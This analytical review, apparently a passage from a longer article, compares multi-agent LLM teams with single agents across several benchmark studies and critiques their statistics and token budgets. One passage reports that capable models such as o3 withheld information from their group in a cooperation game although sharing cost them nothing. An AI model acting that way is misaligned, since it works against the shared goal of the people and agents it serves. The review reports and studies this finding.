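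The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The December 2025 preprint covered four benchmarks, for a total of 180 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. A later version added SWE-bench Verified and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, which brought the total to 260.

The table orders the benchmarks by the single agent's average score. Scores marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentage changes.

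| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralized, 27.8% |
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
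| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |

In relative terms, the results range from +80.8% for the centralized team on Finance Agent to −70.0% for independent agents on PlanCraft. The average over all teams and benchmarks is −0.3%.

The logs show why the two extremes differ. A financial question splits naturally into parts, so one subagent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third studies operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a wall of diorite, a type of stone, by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting them. The centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.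 The team's messages used up budget that the task needed.

The single-agent score poorly predicts which of these benchmarks benefit from a team. Three of them have single-agent scores between 31% and 35%, but their best teams gain 28.2, 2.9 and 0.6 points. Workbench has the highest single-agent score and still gains 3.5 points with the right architecture. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to matter more.

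Kim and colleagues also report error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. They attribute the lower figure for centralized teams to the orchestrator, which can catch a subagent's mistake before it reaches the final answer. They estimated both figures from the logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often agents fail. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%, while centralized teams failed 53.7%. The 17.2 figure is also hard to interpret because the same study counts no coordination failures among independent agents, which exchange no messages.

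### The regression behind the 45% threshold

The best-known claim from this work is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from a linear regression that predicts the success rate of each of the 260 configurations. The regression has 20 parameters, covering the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline and several measures of coordination. The part that produces the threshold is

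success = … + 0.250*B* + 0.040*A* − 0.236(*B* × *A*) + …

where *B* is the single-agent baseline and *A* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The product term allows the effect of more agents to depend on the baseline. Raising *A* by one unit changes the predicted success rate by 0.040 − 0.236*B*, which is zero when *B* is 0.17. Kim and colleagues translate this into a baseline of about 45%. Below it, more agents raise the prediction, and above it they lower it.

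This estimate is imprecise. The coefficient of *A* is not significantly different from zero (95% interval −0.074 to 0.155), and varying it alone across that range would move the break-even point from 0.3 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.7 above it. The break-even point also falls near the average baseline, about 45%, because the coefficient is so close to zero. A different choice of benchmarks could therefore have put it elsewhere.

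A regression also probably cannot isolate the effect of agent count in these data. The preprint describes its five coordination measures, such as message density and overhead, as constants with one value per architecture. Adding the number of agents makes six quantities, but five architectures allow at most four independent comparisons. If the regression used these constants, many sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well.

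The model's overall fit is modest. In cross-validation, the researchers fit it to four fifths of the configurations and predict the rest, and the predictions account for 37.3% of the variation (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version with only capability, tools and agent count reaches 0.360. Adding the single-agent baseline to an intermediate version lowered R² from 0.363 to 0.358. AIC, which penalizes unnecessary parameters and is better when lower, is −243.2 for the intermediate version without the baseline and −236.3 for the full model. With four benchmarks, R² had been higher, at 0.513, and the product term had been larger in magnitude, at −0.408.

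Results on the same benchmark resemble one another, so the 260 configurations are also not independent tests. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the p-value of the product term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The baseline's coefficient remained significant (p = 0.004), and they present this as robust support for saturation. But that coefficient is positive, which indicates that systems score higher on tasks that a single agent also does well on. This would be true whether or not teams stop helping.

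The two benchmarks added later are a fair test of the threshold, and it did well on them. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%). The scores in the preprint reproduce that figure if the best of the four teams is used for each pair. If the average of the four is used instead, the threshold is right in 13 of 16. Each score rests on only 20 tasks and has a standard error of up to 11 points, so the best of four teams will often beat a low baseline by luck.

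In their journal paper, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Their emphasis has changed. In January 2026, they wrote on Google's research site that "smarter models don't replace the need for multi-agent systems", but the journal paper's title says that capable models can outgrow the benefits of working together.

### Subtracting the baseline creates part of the pattern

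Any error in a baseline enters the gain with the opposite sign. If a single agent fails two more of 20 tasks than it usually would, its baseline is 10 points too low and its gain 10 points too high. Across many models, such errors make low baselines go with large gains even if every model truly gains the same amount. In that case the slope of the gain against the baseline would be

−(variance of the errors in the baseline) / (variance of the measured baselines)

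The scores that Kim and colleagues published for nine models on the two later benchmarks allow a rough check, using the average of the four teams as the team score. On SWE-benchVerified, the gain from using a team falls by 5.2 points for each extra 10 points of baseline score. Sampling error accounts for about 13% of the variance in these baselines and could produce only 1.3 of those 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the gain falls by 4.4 points, and sampling error could produce 3.6 of them. Most of the decline on SWE-bench Verified therefore looks real, but most of the decline on Terminal-Bench could be an artefact.

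Another check takes the baseline from one benchmark and the gain from the other, so that they share no errors. The correlation between baseline and gain then weakens from −0.88 to −0.34 for gains on SWE-bench Verified, and from −0.64 to −0.21 for gains on Terminal-Bench. With nine models, neither of the weaker correlations is distinguishable from zero. The two sets of baselines correlate at 0.70, so a strong general tendency for better models to gain less should still have been visible. The room a model has left to improve on a particular task may matter more than its overall strength.

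The regression cannot show whether more capable models gain less from additional agents, because it has no term for that effect. It measures capability with the Intelligence Index, which averages tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other abilities, and is a poor measure of skill at these tasks. The index puts GPT-5 nano at 59 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55, but when working alone on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75%.

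Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, all with a capability index of 75. GPT-5.2 gained 3 points in its best team (from 45% alone to 48%), while Gemini 3.0 Pro gained 14 (from 36% to 50%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash also gained 14 (from 34% to 48%). The team scores were within 2 points of each other, so the gains differed mostly because the solo scores did.

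One experiment in the study suggests that a stronger model needs fewer agents. As the researchers increased the team from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed diminishing returns beyond five in a centralized team. But the two models differ in many ways, and the study did not compare a model with and without reasoning in any of its 260 configurations.

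### The same model with and without reasoning

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a closer comparison in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (first released as "Think Deep, Think Fast"), using two versions of Llama 70B, an open model from Meta. One is the ordinary Llama 3.3, and the other, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was trained further on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. They tested both on competition mathematics and hard science questions, and ran similar tests on several other reasoning and non-reasoning models.

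They compared majority voting with more elaborate methods. In best-of-N, a model writes several answers, scores each one as a harsh judge, and picks the one with the highest score. Sequential revision works like self-refinement. In mixture-of-agents, a model combines several drafts into a new answer. No method used a separately trained checker, so the model that wrote the answers also made every judgement.

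Almost every elaborate method did worse than a simple vote with the reasoning version of Llama, while some occasionally did better than a vote with ordinary Llama. Compared with voting, then, elaborate methods are more useful for the non-reasoning model. Ordinary Llama still did not match the reasoning version, even with 256 samples per question.

Wang and colleagues suggest that outside feedback distracts a reasoning model from a good line of thought, though they did not test this directly. They found that a reasoning model's correct answers are usually shorter than its wrong ones, so a longer process does not necessarily mean progress. Their results for revision are less certain than those for voting because they ran the revision methods only once to save money. A trained checker might also change the ranking.

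Reasoning models still benefit from repeated attempts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that sampling several answers in parallel improved a model's accuracy with and without thinking. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures for o1 on the AIME, where a vote among its answers added 8.9 points.

Discussion between agents seems to combine less well with reasoning. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested openPangu 7B, a small open model that can answer directly or think first. They ran it alone and in teams in both modes, so the gain from a team can be compared between modes. The "reflection" team splits self-refinement between two agents, and the "plan-and-execute" team has a planner and one worker.

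| Task and team | Thinking off, alone and in a team | Thinking on, alone and in a team | Gain with thinking minus gain without |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, reflection | 84.2%, 89.0% (+4.9) | 95.7%, 91.5% (−4.3) | −9.1 |
| GSM-Hard (harder school mathematics), plan-and-execute | 61.7%, 63.4% (+1.7) | 65.9%, 64.5% (−1.4) | −3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), debate | 86.9%, 90.3% (+3.4) | 90.0%, 91.6% (+1.5) | −1.9 |

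In all three cases, using a team helps less when the model thinks before answering, and in two of them it makes the results worse. The pattern is the same when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. On HumanEval, the reflection team removed 31% of the errors when the model answered directly but doubled the number of errors when it thought first.

With thinking off, reflection solved 8 more of the 164 HumanEval problems than the single model, and with thinking on it solved 7 fewer, so the two effects differ by 9.1 points. If the team and the single model disagree on 10% to 20% of problems, that difference is 1.9 to 2.6 standard errors from zero. It is probably real, but a repeat could easily give a smaller figure.

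The choice of teams also limits the result. Li and colleagues report four kinds of team per task with thinking off but only one with thinking on, and never the kind that did best with thinking off. On HumanEval, for example, they report reflection with thinking on, although plan-and-execute had gained more with thinking off (8.5 points). Both modes also use the same trained model, so turning thinking off is not equivalent to using a model that never had reasoning training.

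Li and colleagues think that further discussion adds noise once a model has found a good solution. Some stronger reasoners also cooperate poorly, but this cannot be a general reason for smaller gains. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, capability did not predict cooperation in either direction across the eight models tested. The agents had to share information to maximize the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by sharing it. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Groups of o3 agents reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

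### Reasoning effort and teams in late 2026

Current models let users vary the amount of reasoning without switching it off. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum effort. Each model built 50 web applications from written specifications, once as a single agent and once as a team leader that could delegate to up to five subagents at a time. The score is the average share of interface tests that an application passes.

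| Model and effort | Score alone | Score in a team | Gain in points (95% interval) | Cost per application, alone and in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22, $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82, $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08, $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77, $122 |

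Only Sol's gain at medium effort is statistically significant. It came from a baseline of 77.6%, so the 45% threshold does not apply to this benchmark. The two percentages measure different things, because an application can pass most of its tests and still have faults, while most tasks in the earlier study are scored as solved or failed. Building an application also splits easily into parts such as a database and an interface, which favours teams.

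Sol's gain was 5.9 points smaller at maximum effort than at medium effort, a difference of borderline significance. Only the gain at medium effort is significant on its own, but that isn't enough to conclude that more effort removed the gain. The intervals imply standard errors of about 2.5 points for the gain at medium effort and 1.5 at maximum. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(2.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.9 points, and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 12 points. Both gains come from the same 50 applications, so the true interval could be somewhat narrower or wider.

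Opus shows the opposite tendency, with a gain 3.7 points larger at maximum effort. That difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points and could well be due to chance. Averaged over the two models, higher effort reduced the gain by only 1.1 points, plus or minus about 4 points. The single Opus agent scored 1.7 points lower at maximum effort than at medium effort, which may also have inflated the team's gain. The team at maximum effort scored only 1.7 points higher than the single agent at medium effort, at about 30 times the cost.

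Most of the extra cost comes from rereading, because the software sends a subagent's whole context again with every model call, including the specification and its work so far. At maximum effort, the Opus subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. The two leaders also organized their teams differently. Sol divided the work among parallel subagents within minutes, and its team at maximum effort finished in 28 minutes, compared with 38 for the single agent. Opus usually wrote a common plan for how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Its team at maximum effort took 174 minutes, compared with 75 for the single agent.

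For Sol, effort and teamwork seem to fix many of the same faults. Raising the single agent's effort from medium to maximum added 11.4 points, and giving the medium-effort agent a team added 7.3. Doing both added 12.8 points, less than the 18.7 expected if the two benefits were separate. Maximum effort alone achieved most of that gain and cost $4.82 per application, compared with $8.54 for both.

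## Does the advantage survive when one agent may think as long as the team?

The advantage mostly disappears, at least on questions that a model answers by reasoning from memory. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the units of text a model generates while reasoning before its final answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.8% for debate and 37.9% for a team working in sequence. But most of the teams beat the single agent when the limit was very low, and debate beat it at every limit in one of the eight combinations of model and question set.

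### Why teams spend more

Teams use more tokens than single agents because every agent has to read the task, the agents write messages to one another, and another call usually combines the results. Many designs also attempt the same question several times. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and Vals AI's application-building teams cost about 2 to 5 times as much as single agents.

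Reasoning models generally score higher when they think longer, so it helps to split a team's gain into two parts:

gain = (team − one agent with the team's budget) + (one agent with the team's budget − one agent with a smaller budget)

When a team may think longer than a single agent, the difference in their scores combines the effect of the arrangement with the effect of the extra thinking. In Tran and Kiela's averages, debate with a limit of 1,000 tokens scored 9.8 points higher than one agent with a limit of 100. Raising the single agent's limit to 1,000 added 12.8 points to its score. The arrangement itself therefore lowered the score by 3.0 points.

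### One agent against five teams

Tran and Kiela tested four reasoning models from three families: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used "multi-hop" questions, which require linking several facts, from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. For example, a multi-hop question might ask what year the university attended by a certain bridge's designer opened. From MuSiQue, they kept only the questions that require four facts.

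The prompts contained no documents and the models had no tools. The single agent made one call, so it was also a single pass. The teams split the same limit among their workers in five ways:

- In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, a worker handles each step and passes on its result, and a final agent writes the answer.
- In the subtask team, a planner picks out independent parts and the workers solve them in parallel.
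- In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each receive the whole question.
- In debate, there are two agents, and a judge picks one of their revised answers.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two collections. "Longer" is the single agent when it is also instructed to look for ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering.

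| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Longer | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
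| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at 500 tokens and above. Its lead over the sequential team stays at about 4 points from 1,000 tokens onward, but its lead over roles, debate and the ensemble shrinks to less than 1 point at 10,000. In each of those three designs, at least two agents attempt the whole question independently.

The published confidence intervals are too narrow for judging these differences. For a single Qwen3 agent on MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, the interval runs from 26.0% to 27.1%, but random sampling of 1,175 questions would by itself give a margin of about 2.5 points either way. A few intervals do not contain the score they are reported for.

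Tran and Kiela also counted the questions that only one of the two systems answered correctly. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the sequential team on 72. With Qwen3, the counts were 96 and 60. The single agent therefore led by 4.4 points (±2.3) with Gemini and 3.1 points (±2.1) with Qwen3, and these leads are unlikely to be due to chance. In eight comparisons with lightly or thoroughly paraphrased questions, the single agent still led the sequential team by 2.5 to 6.0 points.

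The reasoning texts suggest why the sequential team lost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This breadth sometimes helped. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning 42% of the time and in the single agent's 13% of the time. On the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team had more often drifted from the question's conditions. In 23 of those cases, one of the team's workers had written down the correct answer, but the team did not return it.

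### A limit is not the amount used

Tran and Kiela gave every system the same maximum amount of thinking but did not force any system to use all of it. Qwen3's results on FRAMES show how much the amount used can differ from the maximum.

| System | Limit of 1,000: score and tokens used | Limit of 10,000: score and tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 25.2%, 800 | 26.3%, 1,307 |
| Sequential | 22.5%, 889 | 25.8%, 1,808 |
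| Debate | 22.8%, 1,000 | 24.0%, 4,061 |
| Roles | 24.0%, 999 | 27.1%, 4,850 |
| Ensemble | 21.0%, 1,000 | 26.3%, 5,571 |

The single agent stops long before the higher limit, while the teams keep using tokens because each worker starts afresh. The ensemble needs more than four times as many thinking tokens to equal the single agent's score. For the open models, this unequal use strengthens the case for the single agent. It also means the columns for 5,000 and 10,000 tokens do not compare equal amounts of thinking. The single agent might have scored higher if it had used its remaining tokens on further attempts.

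Counting only thinking tokens favours teams in another way. The limit excludes prompts and final answers, and a worker's message to the next worker counts as a final answer, so the worker can reason a little in that message without using the budget. The limit also excludes the tokens used to reread the task in every call, so two systems with equal thinking budgets can still cost very different amounts to run.

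With Gemini, researchers cannot be sure how much thinking took place. Google describes the thinking budget as a guide that the model can exceed or fall short of. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked alone on MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the reported thinking averaged 1,687 tokens, but the visible reasoning came to about 359. With a limit of 1,000, the visible reasoning was almost as long, at about 354 tokens. The visible text may omit part of the thinking, in which case the reported count is the better measure. Tran and Kiela could not determine whether it does, and compared systems by requested budget.

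This uncertainty matters most at the 100-token limit, the only one at which teams had the higher averages. Qwen3 and the Llama model kept to the limit almost exactly, and with them the sequential team led the single agent by only 2.1 points, compared with 12.7 points with the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest gap was on FRAMES, where the team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. But the team's reported use was 281 thinking tokens, nearly three times its limit, while the single agent used 84.

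Overspending may not explain the whole gap. With a limit of 500 tokens, the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent used a reported 494 on FRAMES and still scored only 60.0%. Reasoning in the workers' uncounted messages could account for the rest, as could a real benefit from splitting the question when thinking is this short. Since 100 tokens is only a few sentences, results from the 100-token setting are weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use.

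Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is harder to dismiss. Its score was higher than the single agent's at all six limits:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Longer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.8% | 37.3% | 41.2% |
| 500 | 39.1% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.3% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| 2,000 | 41.2% | 44.9% | 44.8% |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.8% | 43.6% | 45.8% |

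With a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate's reported thinking was three times the single agent's. With a limit of 1,000, its reported thinking was lower (661 tokens against 816) and it still led by 3.1 points, but its visible text contained about twice as much reasoning as the single agent's. Averaged over the five limits from 500 tokens up, prompting the single agent to think longer cuts debate's lead by more than half, from 3.8 points to 1.6. Debate might have done better with a fuller prompt for its critics, because the published template includes the opponent's answer but not the question.

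Tran and Kiela also ran five Gemini models on MuSiQue with no limit. With four of them, the sequential team did about as well as the single agent, scoring within 0.3 points of it. These four included the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, with which the single agent scored 49.1% and the team 48.9%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the single agent led by 3.9 points.

Repeating the experiment on newer Claude models would require a different method. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.7 onward reject requests that set a fixed thinking budget. Developers instead choose an effort level and can cap total output length. A researcher could still match the single agent and the team on total output or cost, but not on thinking alone.

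### The argument from the data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team makes from *C*. The mutual information I(*Y*;*C*) measures how much seeing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The derivation takes four steps:

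1. The team makes *M* from *C*, perhaps with some randomness. Someone who already knows *C* therefore learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*, so I(*Y*;*M* given *C*) = 0.
2. The information that *C* and *M* together hold about *Y* can be added up in either order: I(*Y*;*C*) + I(*Y*;*M* given *C*) = I(*Y*;*M*) + I(*Y*;*C* given *M*).
3. Removing the term that equals zero leaves I(*Y*;*C*) = I(*Y*;*M*) + I(*Y*;*C* given *M*).
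4. The last term cannot be negative, so I(*Y*;*C*) ≥ I(*Y*;*M*).

Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely towns, one for each combination of northern or southern and coastal or inland. The context shows that the town is northern and coastal, which identifies it and supplies two bits of information. If a worker passes on only that the town is northern, the message carries one bit, and the next agent has to guess between two towns. If the worker passes on both clues, the team matches a single agent that has the full context, but no message made from that context can make the team do better.

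The result also applies to error rates. An ideal predictor with the context could write the team's messages itself and apply the team's decision rule, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent with full access to the context is "information-theoretically guaranteed to perform at least as well".

The theorem is correct, but it does not explain the results. In all five teams, the final agent sees the original question as well as the workers' outputs. No agent can look anything up, and all use the same model, so everything a worker writes comes from the question and that model's memory. The final agent therefore has as much information about the answer as the single agent does, and the inequality implies that an ideal predictor would do equally well with either agent's input.

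Thinking tokens cannot add information about the answer either, because the model generates them from the question. Yet raising the single agent's limit from 100 to 1,000 tokens added 12.8 points, because thinking adds computation. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people need some working to find them. The inequality does not cover computation, so it cannot be used to decide whether one long calculation or several short ones makes better use of a fixed number of steps.

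Real models also fall short of the ideal predictor. In the example of the towns, suppose a single model has both clues but overlooks the second one 60% of the time and then guesses. It will be right 70% of the time. A team whose worker passes on both clues 90% of the time, and one clue otherwise, will be right 95% of the time if the final agent uses what it receives. The team has no more information than the single model but uses it better. Tran and Kiela accept this limit on their argument, and they tested their prediction that a team can catch up when a single agent uses its context poorly.

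### What happens when the reasoning is damaged

The test used Qwen3 on MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. After a model wrote its reasoning and before it wrote its answer, a program damaged the reasoning by either deleting words, replacing them with a blank marker, replacing them with random tokens, or inserting irrelevant sentences. The table gives the single agent's score first and the sequential team's second. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the team scored 22.9%.

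| Damage to the reasoning | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (30%, 50%, 70%) | 24.5%, 22.1% | 21.6%, 21.9% | 22.9%, 21.5% |
| Blank markers (30%, 50%, 70%) | 23.4%, 22.1% | 22.3%, 22.3% | 22.0%, 23.1% |
| Random tokens (30%, 50%, 70%) | 24.3%, 21.7% | 23.1%, 22.3% | 20.0%, 22.5% |
| Irrelevant sentences (10, 20, 30) | 25.7%, 22.8% | 25.4%, 23.2% | 25.6%, 23.3% |

The team scores higher than the single agent when random tokens or blank markers replace 70% of the reasoning. If the two systems disagree about as often as they did with the reasoning intact, the margin of error is about 2.1 points. The team's 2.5-point lead with random tokens slightly exceeds that, but it is the team's largest lead in twelve comparisons, so chance is harder to rule out. The 1.1-point lead with blank markers could easily be chance.

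Random tokens hardly affected the team, whose score stayed between 21.7% and 22.5%, while the single agent's score fell by 6 points. One reason may be that the program damaged only the thinking. Each worker still passed an intact message to the next, so the team had a record of its progress outside the thinking, which the single agent lacked. With 70% random tokens, both systems scored about what they had scored with a limit of 100 thinking tokens (20.0% and 22.0%), which suggests that heavy damage removed most of the benefit of thinking.

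Tran and Kiela connect the experiment with the difficulty models have with long or noisy contexts. But the question stayed intact and short, so the experiment did not test whether a team copes better with a long document full of irrelevant material. In the closest condition, which added irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, the single agent was ahead at every level.

### More tokens without higher scores

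*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on a wider range of tasks, from mathematics and programming to following detailed instructions. Its framework, BenchAgent, gave every system the same tools, tasks and scoring. All the systems used GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, so the results show what happens without reasoning training. Each system answered 3,302 questions in each of three runs.

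| System | Correct answers | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent (a search for better agent prompts) | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| ChatEval (discussion between roles) | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis (planner and workers) | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL (role-playing dialogue) | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen (conversing agents) | 67.9% | 0.49 |

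Fu and colleagues did not give the single agent and the teams equal budgets. They limited the number of steps in each run of the basic agent, but a team could start as many runs as its design required. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, which may partly explain their low scores. ChatEval and debate did not have this disadvantage, but they still lost to the single agent overall.

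EvoAgent's lead is consistent across the three runs, but it comes mostly from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% compared with the single agent's 78.3%. Without BBH, the lead shrinks from 3.1 points to about 1.2. EvoAgent also used a third fewer tokens than the single agent on BBH, so extra computation cannot explain that gain. The prompts it evolved might explain it, and researchers could test this by giving the best of those prompts to a single agent.

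Results on individual benchmarks varied much more. ChatEval raised the score for following instructions from 63.1% to 85.3%, and debate raised the score on HumanEval from 85.0% to 94.7% with about two and a half times the tokens. On the AIME, every team scored below the single agent's 48.9%, and ChatEval scored 4.4%. In one ChatEval run on 371 school mathematics problems, discussion changed a correct first answer to a wrong one 36 times and corrected a wrong one only 6 times.

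Fu and colleagues also ran GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web and reading files. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 77 tasks to the single agent's 62 and used 28% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the single agent solved 51, Jarvis solved 43, and the other teams all did worse than Jarvis. Each result comes from one run, and Jarvis was the best of six designs with GPT-4.1, so its lead there may be partly luck.

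Changing the harness made more difference than any of the six designs. GPT-4.1 solved 110 GAIA tasks when the researchers ran it in a workflow built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This workflow can create agents as it runs, but it also has its own software and limits, so the result cannot be attributed to teamwork.

### Turning a team into one agent

If a team mostly passes the same material from one copy of a model to the next, a single agent should be able to do the whole job. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested this by rewriting each team member's role as a "skill", a set of instructions that one agent can choose to follow. For example, a mathematics team with separate agents to break up the problem, solve it and verify the result became a single call with three labelled parts. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini, another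 non-reasoning model.

| Task | Score as a team | Score as one agent | Tokens as a team | Tokens as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| HotpotQA (linking facts) | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. For HumanEval, Li checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, so a program that gave wrong results could still count as correct. All the scores are multiples of 2%, so each task may have had as few as 50 questions. The differences in score would then amount to one or two questions.

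Li sets three conditions for such a conversion: the agents' work can be put in order, every agent sees the whole shared history, and all use the same model. A pipeline or a writer and critic can meet these conditions, but debate and teams whose members hold private information cannot. Independent sampling also fails, because later attempts in the same context can see the earlier ones. This division fits Tran and Kiela's results fairly well. Their sequential team, which is close to a convertible pipeline, never matched the single agent at budgets above 100 tokens, while the teams that nearly matched it all relied on independent attempts.

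One agent can also have too many skills to choose from. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o picked the right skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li describes a sudden drop beyond a critical size, though the fitted curve looks more gradual, falling to roughly 72% at 50 skills and 45% at 100 for GPT-4o-mini. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors, and the models made none with 20 clearly distinct skills. Sorting a large library into categories restored some of the lost accuracy.

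In 2026, Anthropic broadly advised developers to keep work in the main agent unless there is a specific reason to separate it. It reported in January that some teams had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompts for one agent gave equivalent results. It recommends dividing work by the context each part needs. By that rule, planning, writing and testing the same feature belong together, because the tester benefits from knowing why the code was written that way. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

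Anthropic makes exceptions when irrelevant material is filling the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when specialization would help an agent choose among its tools. In the first case, a subagent can read a customer's order history of more than 2,000 tokens and return the 50 to 100 that matter. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes the same problem in long programming sessions, where every file the agent reads stays in its context, slowing responses and raising the cost. Specialization may help when an agent has more than about 15 to 20 tools, which is close to the point at which Li's models began to choose badly. Even then, Anthropic suggests first trying a search tool that loads only the tools a task needs.

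Better models can change which parts of a system are worth keeping. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context filled up, so engineers added resets that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, which made the resets useless. The article advises developers to keep asking what they can remove. It also reports that subagents still improved Claude Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a web-search test, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The article does not say how many tokens each side used, so the gain may include extra computation.

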